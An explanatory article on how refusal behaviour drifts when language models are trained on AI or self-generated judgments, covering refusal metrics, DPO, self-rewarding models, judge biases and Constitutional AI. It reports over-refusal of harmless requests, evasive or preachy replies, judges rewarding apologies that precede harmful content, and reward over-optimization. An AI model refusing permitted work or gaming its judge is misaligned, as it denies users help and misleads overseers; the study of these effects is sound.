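# Safety behavior drift in models that score their own refusals

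## How a model comes to score its own refusals

Most companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. In much of this training, a person or a program scores the model's answers, and the training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers first used human raters, or programs fitted to human ratings. Many now use a language model as the rater, and in some designs the model rates its own answers.

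In this kind of design, the model writes a refusal, rates it against its other answers to the same request, and is trained on those ratings. If the ratings favor refusals slightly too much, the next version refuses slightly more often, and it then rates the answers in the next round. This bias might grow or fade over later rounds. Safety drift is any change over rounds of training in how often a model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, or how easily a jailbreak works on it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse.

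The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that scores its answers is called the judge. In self-judged training, the reward comes from the policy's own verdicts or sampled answers. An outside judge, such as a fixed safety classifier, applies a standard that does not change with the policy.

### Two errors and three measures

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The second error is called over-refusal, and a single alarming word is often enough to cause it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a well-known case from the early chat models, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a computer program) and the model declines to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

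Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones and sorts the replies by hand. The figures are invented.

| What the model does | 100 harmful prompts | 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and gives nothing harmful | 88 | 12 |
| Declines, then gives harmful detail anyway | 2 | 0 |
| Answers, with nothing harmful in the answer | 3 | 88 |
| Answers with harmful content | 7 | 0 |

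The refusal rate on the harmful prompts is (88 + 2) / 100, or 90%. The over-refusal rate is the refusal rate on the harmless prompts, 12%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, (2 + 7) / 100, or 9%. Testers usually also send the harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks and recompute the attack success rate, since a model that refuses a plain request may answer a disguised one.

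The refusal rate and the attack success rate do not add up to 100%, because a reply that refuses can still be harmful. The odd row in the table, where the model declines and then gives the detail anyway, occurs in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this behavior in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The model declined to name an injection dose, then gave specifics on how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders counted many such replies as failures, even when the reply discouraged drug use.

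All three numbers are needed, since a model that refuses all 200 prompts has an attack success rate of zero. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this problem with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits ("kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person"). Llama 2, Meta's chat model of that year, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A Mistral model without guardrails fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but it complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested.

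Many safety tests still omit harmless prompts. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which studies harmful requests disguised by an encoding, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the encoded harmful prompts. The model may have recognized the harm, or it may refuse anything encoded, and only testing it on encoded harmless prompts could show which. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) follows better practice by measuring how often models refused harmless prompts at the exact settings used for its attack results. This over-refusal rate was 32% on one model and 3% on another, with or without the defense being tested, so blanket refusal cannot explain the fall in attack success on either model.

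The counts are also less reliable than the table suggests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human labelers to mark a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, which a search for phrases like "I can't help" would miss. Attack success is even harder to measure. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic evaluators the same replies to 520 harmful requests under one attack. On the replies of Llama-3-8B, one classifier put the attack success rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%, while a human reader found 5.0%. The first classifier mostly missed fake news and fake reviews. The second one's figure was too high mainly because it counted some refusals as successes, most of them replies to requests for bombs or weapons. The rate also depends on the cutoff, since one judge's scores on a scale of 1 to 5 gave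 4.6% with a threshold of 3 and 1.3% when only the top score counted.

A change of a few points between two rounds therefore can't be interpreted as drift unless the evaluator, its cutoff, and the system prompt (the standing instruction that an operator places before the conversation) all stayed the same. Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals on safe prompts from 38% to 14% without any training. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests and had no over-refusals. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's consumer site, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%.

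### Rewards, preference models and DPO

A reward is a number attached to an answer, and training pushes the policy toward answers with higher numbers. For most conversation nobody can write down a formula for that number, so developers fit a preference model, which many papers call a reward model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, and they fit a model that gives the better answer the higher score. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns a gap in scores into a probability:

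P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A preference model uses the gap between two responses' scores to predict how likely a labeler is to prefer the higher-scored one. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of one point gives 73%. Since only the gap counts, the model learns a tendency to rank refusals above or below the alternatives, rather than a rule of the form "refuse this". The labelers' feelings about refusals shape that tendency.

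The policy then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, keeps the policy close to a reference model, which is normally the policy as it was before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy from moving toward kinds of answers on which the preference model is no longer accurate. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

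Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate preference model. The penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales. Turned around, that equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

reward of an answer = β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

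The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so training can work on the pairs directly. It raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with larger steps for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. If the winner is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that prompt and, to some unknown extent, similar prompts.

With β at 0.1, a common value, a policy that doubles the probability of a refusal and halves the probability of the competing answer raises its implied preference for the refusal only from 50% to about 53%. The loss continues to drive the two probabilities apart well beyond that point, so the penalty allows large shifts in refusal behavior if the pairs consistently favor the same kind of response.

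A preference model's scores may be misleading, because any such model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. If training pushes too hard on such a score, the result is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the behavior it stands for gets worse. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained one preference model on each half, and used only one as the reward. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's scores stopped carrying over to the other model's. He lists over-refusal among the common signs of over-optimization in early chat models, although he blames individual cases on data guidelines and deployment settings as much as on the training method.

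### One round of the self-rewarding method

In ordinary RLHF the preference model stays frozen while the policy trains. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, saw that as a ceiling, because a frozen judge cannot get better as the policy does. The team, from Meta and New York University, let the policy be its own judge. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The resulting model, M1, then went through this round:

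1. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) writes new prompts.
2. M1 writes four different answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades each answer from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. It does so three times, and the average is the score.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the pair goes in the bin.
5. DPO on these pairs turns M1 into M2.

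M2 then repeats the procedure as writer and judge, which produces M3. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The paper's three iterations include the supervised fine-tuning that produced M1, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice. The loop also depended on an outside model. The team decided when to stop each DPO run by having Claude 2 compare outputs on 253 validation prompts.

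The rubric gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and none for safety. If M1 answers a harmful prompt twice and refuses it twice, a judge applying the rubric literally might score the full answers 4.0 and 3.3 and the refusals 1.0 and 0.7, since a refusal doesn't give the user what they wanted. The pair would then be the best answer against the worst refusal, and DPO would teach compliance. But the judge is a language model with its own biases, and it may score a courteous refusal higher than the rubric's usefulness criterion warrants. If all four samples are refusals, the prompt yields no pair when their scores are identical, and when the scores differ, the pair only teaches one style of refusal over another. Training therefore affects the choice to refuse mainly on borderline requests, where the policy answers in some samples and refuses in others.

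The method improved the model on the measures that Yuan and colleagues did take. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard instruction-following test rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. The model's judgments agreed with held-out human rankings on 78.7% of pairs at M1 and 81.7% at M3. Average answer length also grew from 1,092 to 2,552, which the team acknowledged might account for part of the gain because graders tend to favor longer answers.

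The researchers ran no safety evaluation and listed it as future work. They hoped that, because judging improved from round to round, a model used to judge safety might also improve, with later versions catching dangerous cases that earlier ones missed. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they measured improvement only in ranking ordinary answers by general quality, and a judge can get better at that while getting worse at scoring refusals. Evidence on this question came only from later experiments with self-scoring loops.

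### Four degrees of self-judging

"The model trained on its own feedback" can describe very different training setups. It helps to distinguish them by who or what scores the refusals, because that determines what a change in refusals can mean.

| Who scores refusals | What can change from round to round |
|---|---|
| The policy itself | The answers and the standard |
| A frozen relative, such as an earlier copy of the policy | The answers |
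| A separate safety classifier | The answers |
| Nothing scores safety | The answers, with no standard for refusals at all |

Take one finding, a rise in over-refusal from 12% to 20% over three rounds, and read it under each arrangement.

When a model judges itself, the rise may come from the model getting better at meeting a constant standard that always favored refusals, or from the standard moving as the model changed. Only the second kind of change can reinforce itself. To tell the two apart, researchers can save a set of refusals and full answers from the start and have every later version of the model grade them. Yuan and colleagues did something similar for general quality, using held-out human rankings, but not for refusals. The model's own safety scores are not evidence in such a loop, because a model that has become more lenient also grades more leniently.

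If the judge is a frozen model related to the policy, the scoring standard stays fixed during training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, for example, a language model's verdicts train a preference model, which is then frozen. If over-refusal rises in such a setup, the policy is either approaching what the judge ranked highly from the start or has over-optimized and found answers the judge overrates. The judge's biases can still do harm, particularly if the judge and policy share a blind spot from common training, but they do not change with the policy, so more rounds against the same judge push the policy in the same direction.

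With a separate safety classifier, the standard comes from outside the policy. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small reasoning model this way. On harmful prompts, a moderation classifier scored the final answer, and the reward was one minus the highest harm score in any category. A flat refusal does very well under this reward, so over-refusal would probably rise unless training also rewarded helpfulness. Kim and Kumar therefore mixed in harmless prompts with a separate helpfulness reward, to keep the model from collapsing into strict refusals. In this setup, the first explanation to consider for a rise from 12% to 20% is the balance between the two rewards, and the second is the classifier's mistakes. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, so a policy trained against it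 would get no signal about fake news, however many rounds it ran.

Some training doesn't score safety at all. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, rewards the model for correct mathematical answers, which a program can check. If over-refusal rises or refusals of harmful requests fall during this training, the change is a side effect. Its size may depend on how much the training changes the model overall. Lambert describes work in which the loss of earlier skills closely tracked the distance between the trained and original models (R² of 0.96), though refusals may not follow the same curve.

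The 2024 self-rewarding method partly fits two rows of the table. The policy acts as the judge, and that judge changes every round, but the rubric never mentions harm. The judge grades any refusal among the four samples for usefulness, and training also changes how it assesses usefulness. A change in refusals under this method could be self-reinforcing or just a side effect, and the refusal rate alone would not be enough to tell which.

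## How AI judges rate refusals

An AI judge favors or disfavors refusals before anyone trains a model on its verdicts. To measure this bias, researchers give the judge a fixed set of answers, including some refusals, and compare its verdicts with human votes or with its own verdicts on altered copies of the answers. This audit can show what signal a training run would start with, but it can't show drift because no model changes during it.

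### Human votes and AI verdicts on the same refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read two models' answers and vote for the better one or for a tie. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B also judge 49,938 of these answer pairs, all from single-prompt conversations. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers identified the refusals, with 88% accuracy overall. It separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as no access to current news.

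| Who judged | Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | Technical refusals: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

The win rates overstate the gap between users and the judges, because users called far more ties, even on ordinary answers (31%, against 9% for GPT-4o and 3% for Llama). Excluding ties, ethical refusals, which give a moral reason, won about 14% of the time with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. Technical refusals won 26%, 31% and 27% of the time. The judges therefore rated ethical refusals much higher than users did, and technical refusals only slightly higher.

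Because refusals also tend to be short and sometimes face another refusal, Pasch ran regressions that control for an answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the same features of the opposing answer. With those controls, an ethical refusal cut the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal cut it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges penalized technical refusals more. Similarly, in the regressions on losses, an ethical refusal raised the chance of losing by 27 points with users, compared with 6 with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

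With both judges, ethical refusals still lost more often than they won. The Bradley-Terry formula, under which the ratio of wins to losses equals e^(score gap), gives a rough estimate of the score gaps if we ignore ties and treat all opponents as alike. The users' ratio of 0.16 puts an ethical refusal about 1.8 points below a typical opponent, compared with 0.5 points for GPT-4o's ratio of 0.62 and 0.8 points for Llama's 0.46. A preference model fitted to GPT-4o's verdicts on these prompts would still discourage ethical refusals on average in training, but far more weakly than one fitted to the users' votes.

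Whether the judges rate refusals too favorably depends on the requests, and Pasch sorted the answers but not the prompts. Someone who asked for something harmful has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal, so a judge that disagrees may be right. Pasch takes no position on this. He suspects that the judges' safety training explains the gap between their ratings and users' votes, but he could not see that training and had only two judges to compare.

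Recognizing a refusal is probably fairly easy for strong AI judges, so their disagreement with users is about how much a refusal is worth. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two AI judges and a human annotator labeled 1,540 replies as refusals or not, and each judge's agreement with the human was above 0.89 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *PowerBench* (2026) used a judge with the instruction "Judge completion, not tone", and a second judge disagreed with it on only 5.2% of 2,880 replies.

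### An apology in front of the same answer

Models usually apologize when they refuse, so a judge could learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety and reward it wherever it appears. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 judges from five model families. They took 4,606 answers to 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. Then they began an answer with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, and left the rest unchanged. In one example, a full set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory still followed the apology.

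In the first test, tie detection, a judge sees two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added, and says which is safer. The correct verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the apologetic copy wins minus the percentage it loses, so 100 means the judge always chose the apologetic copy and −100 means it always chose the original. A judge scores zero if it always declares a tie, but also if it picks each copy equally often.

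The second test, winrate shift, is closer to how developers use judges. The judge compares answers from two models, and the researchers record how often each model wins. They then add the apology to all of one model's answers, rerun the comparison and measure how much that model's win rate changes. They repeat this with the other model and average the two shifts.

| Judge | Tie detection | Winrate shift (points) |
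|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The shifts in the second test are much smaller, presumably because two models' answers differ in many ways that matter more than an apology. But a 15-point shift is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. The shifts in a self-judging loop may fall between those in the two tests, because the self-rewarding method compares four samples from one policy, which probably resemble each other more than two models' answers do.

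This bias favors text that looks like a refusal, including a reply that declines and then gives the harmful detail anyway. If a model trained on such verdicts learned to write more of those replies, its refusal rate, as measured by a search for refusal phrases, would rise while the attack success rate stayed the same.

The wording of the apology seems to matter more than other common features of refusals. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also added a closing offer to help with something else, as refusals often do, and it changed no judge's win rates by more than 2 points. Answer order had the largest effect in the realistic test, shifting Claude 3 Haiku 29 points toward the second answer. Developers can correct for order by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, but this doesn't correct for an apology, because it stays with the same answer in both orders.

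Agreement with people is a poor guide to which judges have this problem. If most of the safe answers in a human-labeled set contain an apology, a judge that has only learned to spot apologies will look accurate. The 11 judges matched the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models agreed with the humans more often than smaller models in the same family, but they weren't consistently less prone to the problem. Humans also disagree with each other on such pairs. In *CAREBench*, a child-safety test by Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), annotators gave different preference labels on 29.2% of 120 pairs.

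Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. Their best jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because the last two favor answers in opposite positions. It was far less sensitive than the typical single judge, but apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. A majority vote can cancel biases only when they differ between judges, and nine of the 11 judges favored the apology. Averaging helps even less when a policy grades each of its own answers three times, because every score has the same bias.

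All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may handle apologies better, though *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other strong judges were still highly susceptible to several of the 12 kinds of bias it tested.

### Separating self-preference from quality

When the policy is also the judge, it grades its own writing. Many researchers have reported that models rate their own answers above other models' answers, a tendency known as self-preference. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. To distinguish bias from accurate judgment, an experimenter needs an independent estimate of quality.

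Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias. If σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, then:

- the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(quality gap + bias);
- an unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(quality gap).

Self-preference is the rating a model gives its own refusal minus the rating an unbiased judge would give it, averaged over many prompts. Since no unbiased judge exists, the combined verdicts of three other models served as gold judgments. These agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs, which is decent but leaves room for error.

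Correcting for the gold judgments can reverse a conclusion about favoritism. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judgments gave 54.5%. Without the gold judgments, it would have seemed to favor itself, because the Llama model put the same figure at 50.0%. Two smaller Qwen2.5 models overrated their own answers against the same opponent, by 41.7 points for the one with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion.

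Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor their own text, even when nobody tells them who wrote it, because they favor any text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each next word easy to predict. A model's own output has low perplexity for that model. Four of the six open models they first tested favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than human voters did, and most of the six did so about equally whether or not they had written the answer.

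GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight models in that study, although its perplexities weren't available. It agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. One example involves something close to a refusal. A user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 said that a language model can't see the objects around the user before giving the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo just gave a list. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer, while GPT-4 preferred its own.

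In self-judged training, why a judge favors its own text matters more than how much it does so on average. If the judge adds a fixed bonus to everything it wrote, the bonus cancels out in the self-rewarding method, because all four candidates come from the same model. A preference for familiar text doesn't cancel, because it favors the most typical candidate. If the policy usually refuses a certain kind of borderline request, a stock refusal will tend to be the most predictable sample, and if it usually answers, an ordinary answer will. Either way, the judge would reinforce what the policy already does. This is an inference from experiments on general-purpose answers, none of which measured familiarity on refusals.

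Measurements from 2026 have made the size and even the direction of self-preference much less certain. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) noted that judges often vote for their own wrong answers on questions that are hard for them. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checks whether the judge votes for it just as often. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B voted for its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time, which was 5.1 points below the control rate. Qwen2.5-72B did so 54.1% of the time, 20.0 points above the control rate, so some models are still biased toward their own answers.

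In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two outside models had scored as nearly equal. Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own answers most, picking them 31 points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored its own least, picking them 23 points less often.

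Two other experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether the bias survives when judges don't know who wrote what. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten current models each choose 20 story elements from a shared list and then grade all the selections. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores. Once the team controlled for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the advantage fell to 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. But labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, whichever model had made it.

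Chae and colleagues count this against the familiarity account, because each model's selections had a recognizable pattern that should have been familiar to it. But a list of ready-made sentences may have little of the predictability that Wataoka and colleagues measured. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the opposite on medical answers. Even without knowing who wrote the answers, every judge ranked its own more favorably than outside judges did. Revealing the author reduced the bias slightly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with both human labels and unrelated control judges, also found self-preference in most of the pairs it tested.

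A model may or may not overrate its own work, so a team that plans to train a model on its own verdicts has to test that particular model, preferably on refusals.

### Harm that a model misses in its own answers

A model judging safety may overlook harm in its own replies. *aipsy-judge* (2026) found a large effect of this kind when three leading models graded the psychological safety of chatbot replies. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's replies an average score of 4.14, while the Claude and GPT-5 judges gave them 3.16. The Gemini judge also flagged fewer failures overall. In conversations about a crisis, it flagged 9.7% of replies as failures, compared with 30.8% for Claude. That gap covers all the replies, not just Gemini's, so much of it may reflect general leniency rather than favoritism.

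Other evidence is weaker. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested whether judges favored models from their own family when labeling harm in simulated counselors' replies, and found no such favoritism. A GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed on 60.3% of replies from a GPT counselor and 61.9% from a Gemini one. With agreement this low, the test isn't very sensitive. *ADVERSA* (2026) compared how models judged their own and each other's replies to jailbreak attempts, but its 15 conversations were too few to settle the question.

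Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action more leniently when it appears as their own previous turn than when a user presents the same action. Some models also have trouble recognizing their own refusals. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) asked models whether their earlier output had been a refusal. The answers often conflicted with those of a stronger outside judge, though the sample was small.

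Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They began by suppressing each model's refusals, using an edit to its internal activations, so that it would produce harmful answers to criticize. Each model then went through three steps on 90 harmful prompts:

1. It answered the prompt.
2. It critiqued its answer for harm, under instructions that it could recommend a refusal.
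3. It rewrote the answer in light of the critique.

The two models built on Llama produced much less harmful content after the rewrite. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, mostly because their critiques didn't identify the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1's critiques often identified the problem, but the model added a warning and kept the harmful content when it should have refused.

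The failing models still scored fairly well on a multiple-choice safety test, so they had not lost all knowledge of what is harmful. But when researchers asked the edited Qwen2.5 directly whether a described situation was wrong, it almost always answered no. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 73.7% before the edit to 53.7% after, close to the 50% expected by chance. The edit clearly damaged Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 more than the Llama models, so we can't infer from this experiment how often an unedited Qwen2.5 would miss harm in its own answers. The experiment does show that a model can pass a safety test in one format and judge badly in another, which is a concern for anyone who picks a judge by its test scores.

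### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Some of these biases would push a trained policy toward refusing. A judge that rates moral refusals higher than users do will favor them more often on borderline requests, including harmless ones. Others would push the policy toward compliance, because a judge that fails to detect the harm in an answer has no basis for ranking a refusal above it. Familiarity could push either way, depending on the policy.

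The opposing biases need not cancel out, since they can affect different prompts. Suppose a judge gives 3 points to any useful answer, takes off 4 if it sees harm, and gives every refusal 1 point. (The numbers are invented.)

| Request | What the judge notices | Answer | Refusal | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process | Harm that isn't there | −1 | 1 | Refusing |
| A batch of fake product reviews | Nothing wrong | 3 | 1 | Answering |
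| How to build a bomb | Real harm | −1 | 1 | Refusing |
| How to bake bread | Nothing wrong | 3 | 1 | Answering |

This judge is wrong about the first two requests and right about the others. A policy trained on its verdicts could refuse more harmless requests and answer more harmful ones without changing its overall refusal rate.

An audit can count these mistakes on a fixed set of answers, but it can't show which kind will dominate once training starts, because that depends on what the policy writes. A judge's strong preference for refusals has no effect on a prompt that the policy always answers. Training also favors the highest-scoring samples, which are more likely than average to be overrated, so a bias that looks mild across all answers may be larger among those samples. As the policy changes, it can start to produce answers that were not in the audit, such as an apology followed by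 full instructions.

Evidence about a judge from before training, including Anthropic's check in Constitutional AI that its AI labels were well calibrated, doesn't show how training on the judge's verdicts will change a model. If the model being trained is also the judge, its biases as a judge can change during training, and a small bias might compound over later rounds. Testing this requires training a model on the judge's verdicts.

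## Training for harmlessness on AI verdicts

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chat model to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judged responses against it. Later researchers repeated parts of the method with other models and judges, and some counted refusals more carefully.

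### Self-critique, then AI comparisons

The team began with a helpful-only model, one that human ratings had trained to be useful but not to avoid harm. Their largest models had 52 billion parameters. The supervised stage worked as follows:

1. The helpful-only model answers a prompt that tries to draw out harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. A written instruction asks the model to critique its own answer, for example by listing the ways in which it is unethical or illegal.
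3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer in light of the critique.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prompt has four revisions. Each repeat uses a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

There were 182,831 harmful prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them and a model generated the rest.

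The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique and rewrote the answer directly. Preference models fitted to human labels scored each further revision as more harmless and less helpful. In one published example about shoplifting, the model's second critique described the revised answer as perfect. The third called for stronger condemnation of the theft, and the fourth flagged the result as possibly too intense for young children. These swings probably occurred because the principles were drawn at random, and one of them concerns suitability for children.

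The reinforcement learning stage replaced human judges of harm with an AI judge:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A separate feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, sees them as options A and B. One of 16 comparison principles tells it how to choose.
3. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label, for example 70% for A.
4. The researchers fit a preference model to 182,831 of these AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.
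5. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model against the preference model.

The feedback model labeled each pair once, before reinforcement learning began, so it never judged answers from the later policy. Bai and colleagues suggested refreshing the preference model with new AI labels as the policy changes, but left that to future work. The judge was therefore a fixed model related to the policy, and any drift in this experiment happened over the training steps of a single run, against a constant standard, rather than over repeated rounds of judging.

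The AI judge also compared only answers to harmful prompts. Three of its 16 principles mention helpfulness, and none mentions refusing. The pressure against refusing harmless requests came mainly from the human half of the data.

### Harmlessness and evasion during the run

The team tracked the models through training by having crowdworkers converse with two models at a time and pick the better answer to each message. It collected 8,135 comparisons on harmlessness and 10,274 on helpfulness across 24 snapshots, and converted them into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

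The models trained on AI feedback were more harmless than those trained on human feedback at the same level of helpfulness. They became more harmless without losing much helpfulness. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, the trained model was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

The comparison model learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from human labels. Its harmlessness score fell late in training, although its reward still favored harmless answers. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was growing more evasive, giving canned replies like "I can't answer that". They had told the crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two equally harmless answers, so evasive replies lost those comparisons. A second measure, which didn't penalize evasion, supports this explanation. The team trained a model to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation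 on a scale from 0 to 4. By that measure, the comparison model became steadily less harmful throughout training, though the scale may be poorly calibrated.

The evasiveness probably came from the training labels. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, and a flat refusal does well by that criterion. In the published samples, the human-feedback model declined to answer "What is the best career path if you're a woman?", a clear case of over-refusal, while the AI-feedback model answered it.

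Bai and colleagues report that their AI-feedback model was "virtually never evasive". They based this on reading its answers and gave no rate. A model can also refuse without being evasive, because explaining a refusal counts as engaging with the user. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the style of refusals changed, but very little evidence about how many harmless requests the model turned down.

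The comparison also doesn't show that an AI judge is better than human judges, because the two had different instructions. Some of the AI judge's principles warned against preachy answers, while the human workers received no such warning. Labels from people following the newer instructions might also have produced a less evasive model.

### When the score improves and the answers get worse

With too much training, the AI-feedback models became harsh toward users and formulaic. They told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts. Published samples from a finished model have some of the same tone. When someone asked whether Asians can be trusted, the model lectured them on stereotypes and suggested therapy. These changes would not raise an attack success rate and might not change the refusal rate.

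Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, explain why a policy can over-optimize a harmlessness score even when the preference model is accurate on average. Training reinforces answers that the preference model overrates, and it moves the policy toward answers unlike any in the preference model's training data. In Constitutional AI, the starting policy wrote the pairs of answers in that data. If answers with a reassuring phrase won slightly more often in those pairs, the policy could learn to add the phrase everywhere, and no new label would mark it as excessive.

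Bai and colleagues found that several changes helped, judging by the quality of the answers they read. They corrected the judge's standard directly by rewriting some principles, one of which now tells the judge to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". They also drew from all 16 principles when labeling, which made the preference model more robust than relying on one.

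The remaining change was to make the labels less certain. When the feedback model chose without written reasoning, its raw probabilities worked much better as labels than the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. The team suspects this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Written reasoning spoiled the calibration because it usually ended by committing to one option, which pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. Limiting those labels to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

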